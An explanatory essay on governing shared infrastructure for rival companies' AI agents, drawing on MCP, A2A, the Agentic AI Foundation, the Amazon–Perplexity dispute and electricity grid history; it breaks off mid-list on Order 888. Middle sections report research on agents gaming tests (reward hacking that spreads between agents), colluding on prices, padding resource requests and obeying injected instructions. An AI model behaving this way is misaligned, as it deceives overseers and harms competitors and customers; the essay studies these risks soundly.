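# Who should run shared infrastructure for many companies' AI agents? Lessons from electricity grid operators

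## What is a shared coordination layer for AI agents, and who runs its parts today?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps on behalf of a person or a company. Most current agents pair a large language model with software that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or placing an order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its available tools, observes what happened, and repeats. The report's definition excludes software without that loop, such as a chatbot that only answers a question.

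Companies already use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. As their customers and suppliers do the same, agents from different companies start to deal with one another, and they need some shared systems to do so. An agent has to identify the company behind another agent, find agents that offer what it needs, and exchange messages in a format both sides can read. When agents compete for something scarce, such as delivery slots or computing time, somebody has to allocate it. Somebody also has to detect and stop agents that malfunction or cheat.

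The coordination layer is the set of these shared systems. The operator of a shared system is the body that runs it day to day and applies its rules. The participants are the companies whose agents use it. An operator is neutral if it applies the same rules to all participants and has no stake in which of them gains.

Participants are often rivals, which makes it awkward to choose an operator. The electricity industry has long dealt with a similar problem. In much of North America, a grid operator runs the regional transmission grid and the power market without owning the lines or the plants, and competing power companies depend on its decisions. The record of these grid operators is evidence about how to govern an operator that serves rivals, provided the two cases are alike in the relevant ways.

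### Published rules and running services

A protocol is a published set of rules for how systems exchange messages, while a service is run by somebody who has machines and staff and can refuse requests. The web relies on both. Anyone can write software that follows HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages, without asking permission. But secure browsing also depends on organisations called certificate authorities, which check that whoever asks for a certificate controls the web address in question and can turn applicants away. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and can remove an authority from their list, which more or less ends its business.

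Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "agent infrastructure" for protocols and services together, so long as they sit outside the agents and shape how agents deal with the world. They contrast it with changes to the agent itself, such as further training. In their comparison with road traffic, a training programme changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras are infrastructure. They give it three functions:

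- Attribution ties actions and properties to a particular agent, user or other party. It includes identity binding, which links an agent to a person or corporation with legal standing; certification, which makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use; and agent IDs, which identify one running copy of an agent and point to its certificates.
- Interaction covers the dealings themselves. Agent channels keep agent traffic apart from other traffic to a website or service, and oversight layers let a person step in and change what an agent does. Communication protocols help groups of agents work on a joint task, and commitment devices enforce promises between agents.
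- Response deals with harm after the fact, through incident reporting and through rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions.

Some of these tools do not need a common operator. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can install an oversight layer or a rollback system for its own agents and benefit immediately, even if no other company installs one. But a communication protocol is useful only if the other side uses it too, and an agent ID only if other parties recognise it.

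Chan and colleagues call their catalogue incomplete. None of its nine tools divides a scarce resource among agents that compete for it, and this gap matters a good deal for the choice of operator. An invented example shows how much room for choice there is in dividing such a resource.

### Unloading slots at a port

Suppose a port can unload 100 trucks an hour and 40 haulage firms send trucks there. Each firm has an agent that books its slots. Between eight and nine, four large firms want 20 slots each and 36 small firms want two each, so the agents ask for 152 slots in all.

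The booking system first has to verify that an agent claiming to act for a firm really does. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. The port's operator decides what counts as proof (a company registration, a haulage licence, a cash deposit) and how many agents one firm may register. The limit matters because, if the system hands out slots per agent, a firm can collect ten shares by registering ten agents under ten names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

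The next part is discovery. A haulage agent has to find the booking system and learn which terminals it covers, at what hours and on what conditions. Firms may also want to find one another so they can swap slots when a truck runs late. This requires a directory, and whoever keeps it decides which firms and services to list, what a listing must disclose, and what order the entries appear in.

Protocols settle messaging more fully than any other step. A protocol can specify the format of a request for two slots between eight and nine, one of them for a refrigerated truck, so that 40 agents from a dozen software vendors can all send it. The operator still decides when booking opens, how many requests a firm may send each minute, and what happens to requests that arrive while the system is down. If slots go to whoever asks first, those decisions determine which firms get them.

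Then the operator has to divide 100 slots among 152 requests, and it could do this in three ways. In the first, firms take turns, each getting one slot per round until none remain. After two rounds, every small firm has what it asked for and 80 slots are gone. The large firms split the last 20 and end with seven each. In the second, the operator multiplies each firm's request by 100/152. A large firm then gets about 13 slots. The small firms together get about 47, so 11 of them get two slots and 25 get one, and the operator has to choose which 11 get two. The third is an auction. If the large firms bid $60 a slot and the small ones $40, the large firms win all 80 slots they want, and the small firms get the other 20 through some tie-break. If every winner pays the highest losing bid, the price is $40 a slot.

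| Rule | Slots for the 4 large firms | Slots for the 36 small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 28 | 72 |
| In proportion to requests | 53 | 47 |
| Auction | 80 | 20 |

Each of these rules applies equally to every firm, so an operator could adopt any of them and call itself even-handed. But the large firms get between 28 and 80 of the port's slots an hour, depending on the rule. The auction also raises $4,000 an hour, and somebody has to decide who keeps it.

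Agents will adapt to whichever rule the operator picks. Under the proportional rule, one large firm's agent could ask for 40 slots when the firm needs only 20. That would raise total requests to 172 and the firm's allotment from 13 slots to 23, more than it can use. An agent told to secure enough slots might learn to do this through a few weeks of trial and error, without its owner intending it. The operator could respond by charging for unused slots, capping requests or changing the rule, and each response would suit some firms better than others.

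The operator records requests, bookings and arrivals in a log, and decides how long to keep it and who may read which parts. A haulier could learn a lot from the log about its rivals' customers and schedules. But a firm that suspects unfair treatment cannot check without seeing what the others asked for and got.

Payments can also cause disputes. The system might charge a firm for a no-show when its truck missed the slot because the port's gate jammed. Or a firm might ask for its money back after its agent malfunctions and books 60 slots overnight. A rollback system could cancel those bookings, but Chan and colleagues note that knowing when to undo a decision is a separate question from being able to undo it. In the port example, someone has to decide whether to cancel the bookings while other firms wait for the slots.

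The last step is suspension. An agent might book 30 slots every morning and cancel 25 of them five minutes before the hour, either because of a software fault or to keep slots from competitors. The operator has to decide how much evidence it needs, whether to warn a person at the firm first, and how widely to act. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, tools and history. If the operator blocks only the instance, the firm can start another within seconds, but blocking the whole firm stops its trucks. If the fault lies in software that 12 of the 40 firms bought from the same vendor, blocking that software stops 12 competitors' trucks in one morning, which may be justified. A firm that objects will want to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

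A protocol could specify the message format and parts of identification and payment. For most other matters, the 40 firms would rely on the judgement of whoever runs the booking system, and they would presumably view that judgement differently if one of the four large hauliers ran the system.

### How much governance the agents have in common

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that interacting agents can be assumed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when a company runs its own pipeline of agents for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them governs the whole. In open environments, agents work through public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance comes from many partial sources.

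The port belongs in the federated tier. The same haulage agent could also work in an open environment on the same day, for example by looking for return loads among unknown counterparts on the internet.

The tiers differ in who can act when something goes wrong. A company that governs every agent in a system can halt all of them, whereas each of the 40 hauliers can halt only its own. The hauliers' interests also conflict, which Reid and colleagues identify as a source of new failures. The further a deployment moves from singular governance, the more its safety depends on shared frameworks and collective action that no single company can supply. For each risk they examine, Reid and colleagues say who is in a position to act, and they mark the risks that are currently nobody's responsibility. They make no policy recommendations, so they do not say who should fill those gaps.

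A federated arrangement needs both an agreement and infrastructure, and different bodies can supply them. The agreement sets out who may join, how agents must behave and who pays for damage. The infrastructure consists of the registry, the message servers, the logs and the off switch. The hauliers and the port could write the agreement together and hire a software company to run the booking system. The software company would then decide every point the agreement left vague, and if there were no agreement, its terms of service would serve as the rules. Without the infrastructure, the firms could not check whether the agreement was being followed.

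### MCP, A2A and the foundation that holds them

The industry has so far put most of its common effort into protocols. The two most relevant here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which handles communication between independent agents. Axios reports in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that both are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects.

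Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. An agent can use it to read a calendar, query a database or create a ticket in another program. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains how the specification of July 28, 2026 changed the way MCP works at scale. Previously, a server could open a session and assign it a number that the client had to include in every later request. If a request went to another machine that had no record of the number, it failed. Each request now carries all the protocol information needed to process it, so a company can spread traffic over many machines. This makes large services easier to run, but whoever owns the machines is still responsible for running them.

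Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which moved it into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August 2026. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Companies do not have to show one another how their agents work inside (Agentic AI Foundation, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*). IBM folded a competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and more than 150 organisations now back the standard.

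Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let a reader check cryptographically who issued a card. This is progress, because Chan and colleagues observed in January 2025 that interactions between agents had no authentication system comparable to the log-ins people use. But a signature covers only part of the identification step at the port. It proves that the holder of a certain key issued the card, but somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular haulage firm and that the firm has a licence.

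The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on December 9, 2025 with three projects: MCP, Block's agent software goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Linux Foundation, 2025). By October 22, 2026, the AAIF counted 305 member organisations and listed ten hosted projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Four of those projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba in October, according to *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

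Influence over the foundation depends on the class of membership. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes these terms, with the dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Class | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most 8 members) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nomination rights for a shared seat, which an election fills |
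| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no voting rights |

Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay $20,000 more for Platinum or Gold membership. But the foundation lists Platinum as unavailable because the eight founding members (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) filled the class at launch. A company that joins today cannot buy a guaranteed seat unless one of the eight leaves or the foundation changes its terms. The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, joined in 2026 as an Associate, so it can take part in the foundation's activities but has no vote.

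In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people, none of them from Block. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chaired the board and a Google manager was treasurer. Anthropic, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI had one member each, and a Shopify executive represented all the Gold members.

The foundation and its projects make separate technical decisions. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, according to Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. It meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. Contributors propose and adopt changes to a protocol through the project's own governance model. The committee's formal task is therefore to decide what enters the foundation, while MCP's maintainers work on MCP. The board has also set up seven working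 groups, on subjects such as identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy. Members of every class can join them, and the groups send proposals to the board and the committee.

The foundation describes all this as neutral governance, which is fair in the sense that no single company has a majority on the board and direct competitors have been willing to put their protocols there. Manik Surtani, the foundation's technology chief, described the alternative in the keynote that Vaughan-Nichols covered: "A protocol owned by one vendor is private property." But the AAIF is not neutral in the stricter sense of having no stake in which participant gains, because its board consists almost entirely of people whose employers build agents, sell the platforms that agents run on, or both. These board members are restrained by one another. That may be enough for editing a specification,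 where anyone who dislikes the outcome can see the text and refuse to adopt it, but it would be a weaker safeguard for dividing the slots at the port.

### What nobody runs in common

So far the foundation has not had to divide anything of that kind. The Agentic AI Foundation tells prospective contributors that it supplies projects with infrastructure and visibility, while the project teams keep doing the work. Neither the membership terms nor Nalley's account of the board and committees gives the foundation a role in admitting companies' agents to a shared system, monitoring their traffic or suspending them. Neither rules out such a role, and a working group could propose one.

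Some of the hosted software does control traffic. A program called agentgateway sits between a company's agents and the systems they use, where it routes traffic, applies policies and records activity. But each company that installs the program writes its own policies, so if 40 hauliers each installed it, they would have 40 separate sets of rules and logs.

A port assembling its booking system from existing parts would find plenty for some steps. A2A would carry the messages. For discovery, the port would have to choose among AI Catalog, AGNTCY, ARD, DNS and A2A, which an index of articles from the Agentic AI Foundation lists as efforts to let agents find one another. The same index describes four payment protocols that each cover a different part of a purchase, including AP2, the payment authorisation protocol that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing alongside A2A. None of the foundation's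 ten hosted projects, as the foundation describes them, offers a ready part for allocation or for suspension across companies.

A newer industry group is working on a different problem, which is how customers can move their "context" from one AI tool to another. Context here means the material that makes an agent useful to a particular customer, such as documents, instructions and reusable skills. In a letter entitled Interoperable Context, last updated on December 7, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion commit to supporting standards for this. They accept that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may stay private within one company's product, and that providers may need to protect information about their models. The press has called the group a consortium, but the letter describes a working group and sets out no board, dues or voting rules. If the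 companies keep this commitment, a haulage firm could replace its booking agent with another vendor's without rewriting its instructions. That would make the firm less dependent on any one vendor, but it would not affect how different firms' agents share a port.

Single companies provide most of the services that agents use today. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry lets agents publish A2A addresses and find outside agents. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore hosts A2A servers, and Google Cloud offers tools to build and deploy A2A agents. All three companies have seats on the AAIF's board, so they help govern the common protocols while competing to sell the platforms that run them.

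Huawei has gone further towards running an environment for other companies' agents. It has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent is connecting WeChat to Huawei's assistant and to those of other phone makers, so that users can start a message or call by asking the assistant. Huawei is a Gold member of the AAIF, which gives it a share in one board seat and no special control over A2A. Its position is much stronger within HarmonyOS, where it supplies both the operating system and the assistant that passes requests to apps. A2A sets the form in which Celia hands over a task, but it has no rule for choosing between two apps that could both do the job, so Huawei's software decides unless the user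 does.

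## Why might rival companies need a common operator?

The 40 hauliers at the port could try to manage without a common operator, with each supervising its own agent, following the published protocols and settling disputes by contract. The two main arguments against this arrangement concern safety and fairness. Some failures arise between companies' agents, where no single company can see or stop them, and a company that runs the layer while also competing on it can favour itself. The safety argument calls for an operator with considerable power, but the fairness argument is a reason to worry about who holds that power.

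### Failures that arise between companies

Reid and colleagues describe several ways in which agents from different companies can cause harm even when every company looks after its own. One is cascading infection, which starts when someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a forum post or a supplier's product listing. The agent follows the instructions and passes them to other agents, which may do the same. Reid and colleagues cite a count by Riegler and Gautam of 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count doesn't measure how often agents obeyed.

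A company can protect itself fairly well against this. It can filter incoming text, have a separate agent with no permissions paraphrase it, and limit what its agents may do. Tracing an infection is harder, because each company along the chain sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to another system. To find the source, the companies need a common system that tags each piece of text with its origin and preserves the tag through every handover between them.

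Algorithmic collusion is more awkward because the companies involved gain from it. Suppose several sellers on an online marketplace each tell a pricing agent to maximise profit. After enough price changes, each agent may learn, without exchanging any messages, that rivals match every cut and follow most increases, which makes keeping prices high more profitable. Something similar seems to have happened in German petrol retailing. After stations adopted pricing software, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, according to research by Assad and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite. That software did not use language models. The evidence Reid and colleagues cite for language models comes from simulations. In one, pricing agents settled above the competitive price. In another, agents running on GPT-4o played repeated two-player games and developed simple signals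 of the kind that covert coordination would require. These simulations show that models can reach such outcomes, but provide little evidence of how often they would in a real market with changing costs and new entrants.

Sellers have no reason to report their own agents for colluding, and a customer cannot tell a collusive price from one that is high for other reasons, so somebody has to compare prices across sellers. A competition authority could do this, but it would have to request the data, probably long after the event, whereas an operator already has the bids in its logs.

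Agents can also do damage by reacting alike. If the port's gate jams at 7:40, forty booking agents might all try within the same second to move their trucks to the nine o'clock hour, especially if many of them run on the same model. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that shop for energy contracts on behalf of households. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. The market swings back and forth even though every agent has done its job. Reid and colleagues compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares.

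Their remedies are enforced delays between a decision and its effect, and circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically when it passes a threshold. Both have to cover nearly everyone, because a haulier that made only its own agent wait ten seconds before rebooking would lose its slots to other hauliers.

Voluntary restraint has the same weakness when agents draw on a shared resource. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues that includes a fishery and a pasture, groups of language-model agents with neutral instructions used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have sustained it. A company that holds its agents back loses out to companies that don't, so Reid and colleagues want common, enforced rules. They cite research on how people manage commons, which found that a resource can last if there is monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase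 with repeated offences. That research doesn't settle who should enforce the rules, and in principle the users could do it themselves.

When something goes wrong, the companies have to establish what happened. In another of the report's examples, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises this was a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that takes several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's records would show an unauthorised purchase, while the seller's would show a valid sale. To reconstruct such a case, the companies need a shared way of identifying agents and a log that neither can alter unnoticed. Each company can sign its own entries, but a signature proves only that the company stands by an entry, which may still be false.

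Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for records that the companies cannot join up. They also describe a related monitoring gap, in which a company may log everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern they are part of, because the rest of the pattern is in other companies' logs.

Some of this does not require an operator. A contract is enough for companies to agree on what "delivery" or "authorised" means, report incidents to one another and test their agents together. But comparing behaviour across companies as it happens requires access to everyone's data, and pausing several companies' agents at once requires authority over all participants. Reid and colleagues add that, for a limit on a shared resource, the operator must keep the trigger conditions secret, or agents will learn to stay just below them. Participants would then have to accept stoppages under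 a rule they cannot read, which would be hard to accept if a competitor wrote it.

Much of the evidence for these failures comes from simulations, security demonstrations and older kinds of software. It gives good reason to think they can happen, but very little basis for estimating how common they would be.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

There is better experimental evidence on how misbehaviour passes between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. (Vaid counts an agent again in each round in which it submits work, so the number of separate agents is smaller.)

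Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail that test. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. A cheating agent broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

In an experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of every submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

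To test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. This comparison may overstate the influence of neighbours, since cheaters tend to cluster once cheating has spread. Vaid's experiments that planted a record and changed one feature at a time are stronger evidence that exposure itself affects cheating.

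Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked well if they came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the identical warning. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, versus 30% without them.

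These agents were teammates on coding tasks, whereas haulage agents would work for competitors and would normally see much less of one another's work. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Models differed a good deal too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company can therefore reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, but it can't choose its counterparties' models.

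The finding about the "accepted" label is perhaps the most important for a coordination layer, because whoever runs the shared system issues that label. Suppose the port's booking system grants a padded request for slots and lists it in a log that other firms' agents can read. If Vaid's results carry over, those agents may start padding their requests too. A common operator with poor checks could spread a problem that would otherwise have stayed with one firm. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the group before acceptance. An auditor who corrects the record later can undo part of the harm. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

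### What an operator gains by delivering its own offers first

Reid and colleagues leave the fairness argument aside. They study harm from interactions between agents, not market failures, and they treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants. But those agents have an unusual advantage if the platform also decides whose messages arrive first.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured how large that advantage might be. Working at Microsoft, they built a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searches a catalogue, messages some of the businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

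In one test, researchers gave AI assistants three identical businesses and changed only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, so list order could still affect which businesses weaker models choose.

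The order in which offers arrived had a far larger effect, and it affected every model. Assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

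If delivery order made no difference, three equally good sellers would each get about a third of the sales. An operator that delivered its own seller's offers first might raise that seller's share to 60% or more without changing any prices or search rankings. Rivals would struggle to prove this because they know when they sent their own offers, but only the operator knows when all the offers arrived.

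Bansal and colleagues also found that when assistants got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A platform with its own shopping assistant could make competing assistants perform badly by sending them longer lists.

The experiments used 2025 models in an invented market, and the agents did not learn from experience. Later models may wait for more offers before choosing. A company could also instruct its agent to collect three offers first, which should remove much of the advantage of arriving early. Or the operator could hold all offers for a few seconds and release them together. This would protect even badly designed agents, but an operator with its own seller would lose money. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of what an operator could gain by favouring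 itself, but they are not evidence that any operator has done so.

### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

A dispute over Amazon's online store comes closer to a real case. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into the store, according to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

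Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centres on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser can send to a website to identify itself. Amazon could have blocked Perplexity's assistant using a string that revealed it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon had launched its own AI agent products that year. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

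A district judge ordered Perplexity to stop on March 9, 2026, but the appeals court suspended the order and then, on August 4, threw it out. It reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's own servers never enter them. The judges stressed that they decided only what "access" means in these laws, on the facts before them. They added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

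Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then turned to contract law. On the evening of September 20, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, for violating the store's conditions of use, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). As of that filing, the case was continuing without an injunction, so no court order kept Comet out of the store.

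Amazon has reasons for its position that do not depend on hurting competitors. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In the Perplexity case, however, the Ninth Circuit found the evidence of security risks limited. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's. Amazon is probably acting out of concern for both its customers and its advertising business, but it is hard to tell from the outside how much each matters.

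The dispute is an imperfect example of the fairness problem, since Amazon runs its own shop and never promised to serve rival agents equally. Most people would accept that a shop can choose whom it deals with. The hauliers would have much more reason to object if the operator of the port's booking system could choose whom to serve, because they would have no other way to get their trucks unloaded.

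The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity suggests that unfairness can make shared infrastructure less safe. Nearly every remedy for failures between agents starts with agents identifying themselves. If a company expects a competitor to use that information to shut its agent out, it has a reason to hide the agent. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed its assistant's user-agent string after Amazon blocked it. An operator with no stake in which agent wins could more credibly promise not to exclude agents for identifying themselves honestly.

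### Would private companies supply the layer anyway?

This does not mean that governments should build or run any of the infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Alan Chan argues that private companies will supply most of what agents need and that governments should, for now, mainly monitor the results.

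Chan's argument is based on what customers will pay for. People are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes, so developers have a reason to build these functions. Agents are also worth more if they can deal with websites and with one another, so companies have a reason to build communication protocols and reputation systems. Websites also want to tell useful agents from malicious ones. Chan sees only one gap that clearly requires government involvement. If agents are to present official identity documents, governments have to give other parties a way to verify them.

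Systemic risk is the main exception to this optimism. Few customers choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the whole system, so companies have weaker incentives to reduce such risks. In Chan's example, a group of businesses all use the same company's agent to manage inventory, and an attacker could hijack all their agents by placing one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Chan suggests that emergency circuit breakers might help, as might monitoring that combines anonymised data from different companies. Private companies might provide some of this infrastructure to protect the industry's reputation, but competition could make them share too little information.

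Chan is less sure about neutrality, writing that it was not yet clear whether providers would favour some agents over others. A provider could give preferred agents higher rate limits, secretly exempt them from anti-bot measures or deliver their messages first, and it would have more reason to do so if it also developed agents. Chan therefore recommends watching for favouritism, for example by having consumer protection agencies test new agents and infrastructure. If problems appeared, governments could regulate companies, convene them to write standards, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build the infrastructure themselves, and that people may avoid a government system because they fear surveillance.

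Developments up to late 2026 mostly support the prediction about private supply. Companies wrote MCP and A2A and gave them to a common foundation. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets merchants and banks recognise the agent's purchases. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period.

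The situation is worse for systemic risk. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still described monitoring across companies as a gap, and wrote that no institution had clearly taken responsibility for making different vendors' identity systems work together. This is roughly what we would expect from Chan's reasoning about incentives.

There is now more evidence about neutrality than Chan had. The Microsoft experiments suggest that one form of favouritism on Chan's list, faster delivery of some agents' messages, could decide most sales. The Amazon dispute involves a company that sells agent products and also controls rivals' access to its store. Neither proves that a provider of agent infrastructure has rigged it, so someone who shared Chan's view could reasonably say that monitoring is still the right response.

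Monitoring from outside has limits, though. An agency could enter two identical test sellers in a market and compare their sales, but it would need the operator's delivery records to find out why the results differed. Waiting for clear evidence of systemic risk may also mean waiting for a crisis. Both precedents that Chan cites followed crises. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for share trading after the 1987 crash, and the government created its council for monitoring financial stability after the 2008 crisis.

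Chan mainly asks how much governments should do, but a common operator does not have to be a government body. The hauliers could set up a private company or nonprofit that no haulier controls to run the booking system. This would fit most of Chan's recommendations and leave government with the smaller task of checking that the operator followed its rules.

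## How did electricity grids get independent operators?

If one of the four large hauliers ran the port's booking system, the other 39 firms would be in much the same position as independent power producers in the United States around 1990. These producers could often generate electricity more cheaply than the local utility, but they needed the utility's lines to deliver it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, first ordered utilities to treat their rivals fairly. When complaints continued, it began to push hard for independent operators.

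### Rivals that needed the utility's lines

For most of the twentieth century, a typical utility owned the power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution wires in its area, and sold customers all three as a single service. This caused little trouble while larger and larger plants kept making electricity cheaper, but that stopped in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1985, the average residential price rose by 25% after inflation and the average industrial price by 86%, according to FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), known as Order 888. Utilities had built expensive nuclear and other large plants to meet demand that did not materialize in some areas.

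Meanwhile, a 1978 law required utilities to buy power from certain small producers, and gas turbines improved. By the mid-1990s a new gas plant could generate electricity for 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large coal plants from the previous decade typically generated it for 4 to 7 cents, and large nuclear plants for 9 to 15 cents. Non-traditional producers raised their share of US generation from 4% in 1985 to 10% in 1993.

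Transmission remained a natural monopoly, since it rarely makes sense to build a second set of lines beside the first. The new producers therefore had to send their power over lines owned by the company they hoped to undercut. That company could refuse to carry their power, or carry it on worse terms than it gave itself. FERC thought monopoly owners would inevitably do one or the other, especially if their own plants were expensive.

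Some utilities already shared an operator. PJM, now the largest US grid operator, began in 1927 as a power pool with three members. It had eight by 1996, according to Hogan, Hitt and Schmidt's *Governance Structures for an Independent System Operator (ISO)* (1996). The pool's staff coordinated dispatch (deciding which plants run and how much each produces, normally starting with the cheapest), but the members governed the pool. Each had one vote on the management committee, significant matters required unanimity, and a member that used its veto had to show that the proposal would harm it financially. New England's pool admitted independent producers, but it weighted votes by the amount of customer demand each member served, which left those producers with little say.

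Utilities had worked out how to engineer a common operator decades before anyone needed that operator to be neutral. Neutrality became an issue once companies outside the power pools, or at their margins, started to compete with the members.

### Order 888 and equal terms

Order 888 applied to about 166 utilities. Each had to file an open access tariff, a public document that sets out its transmission services and the terms on which others can buy them. FERC also required what it called functional unbundling, which had three parts:

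- The utility had to buy transmission for its own new wholesale trades under the same tariff as everyone else.
- It had to quote separate prices for power, transmission and ancillary services (supporting services, such as reserves, that keep the grid stable).
- It had to get information about its lines from the same electronic network as its customers when it bought or sold power.

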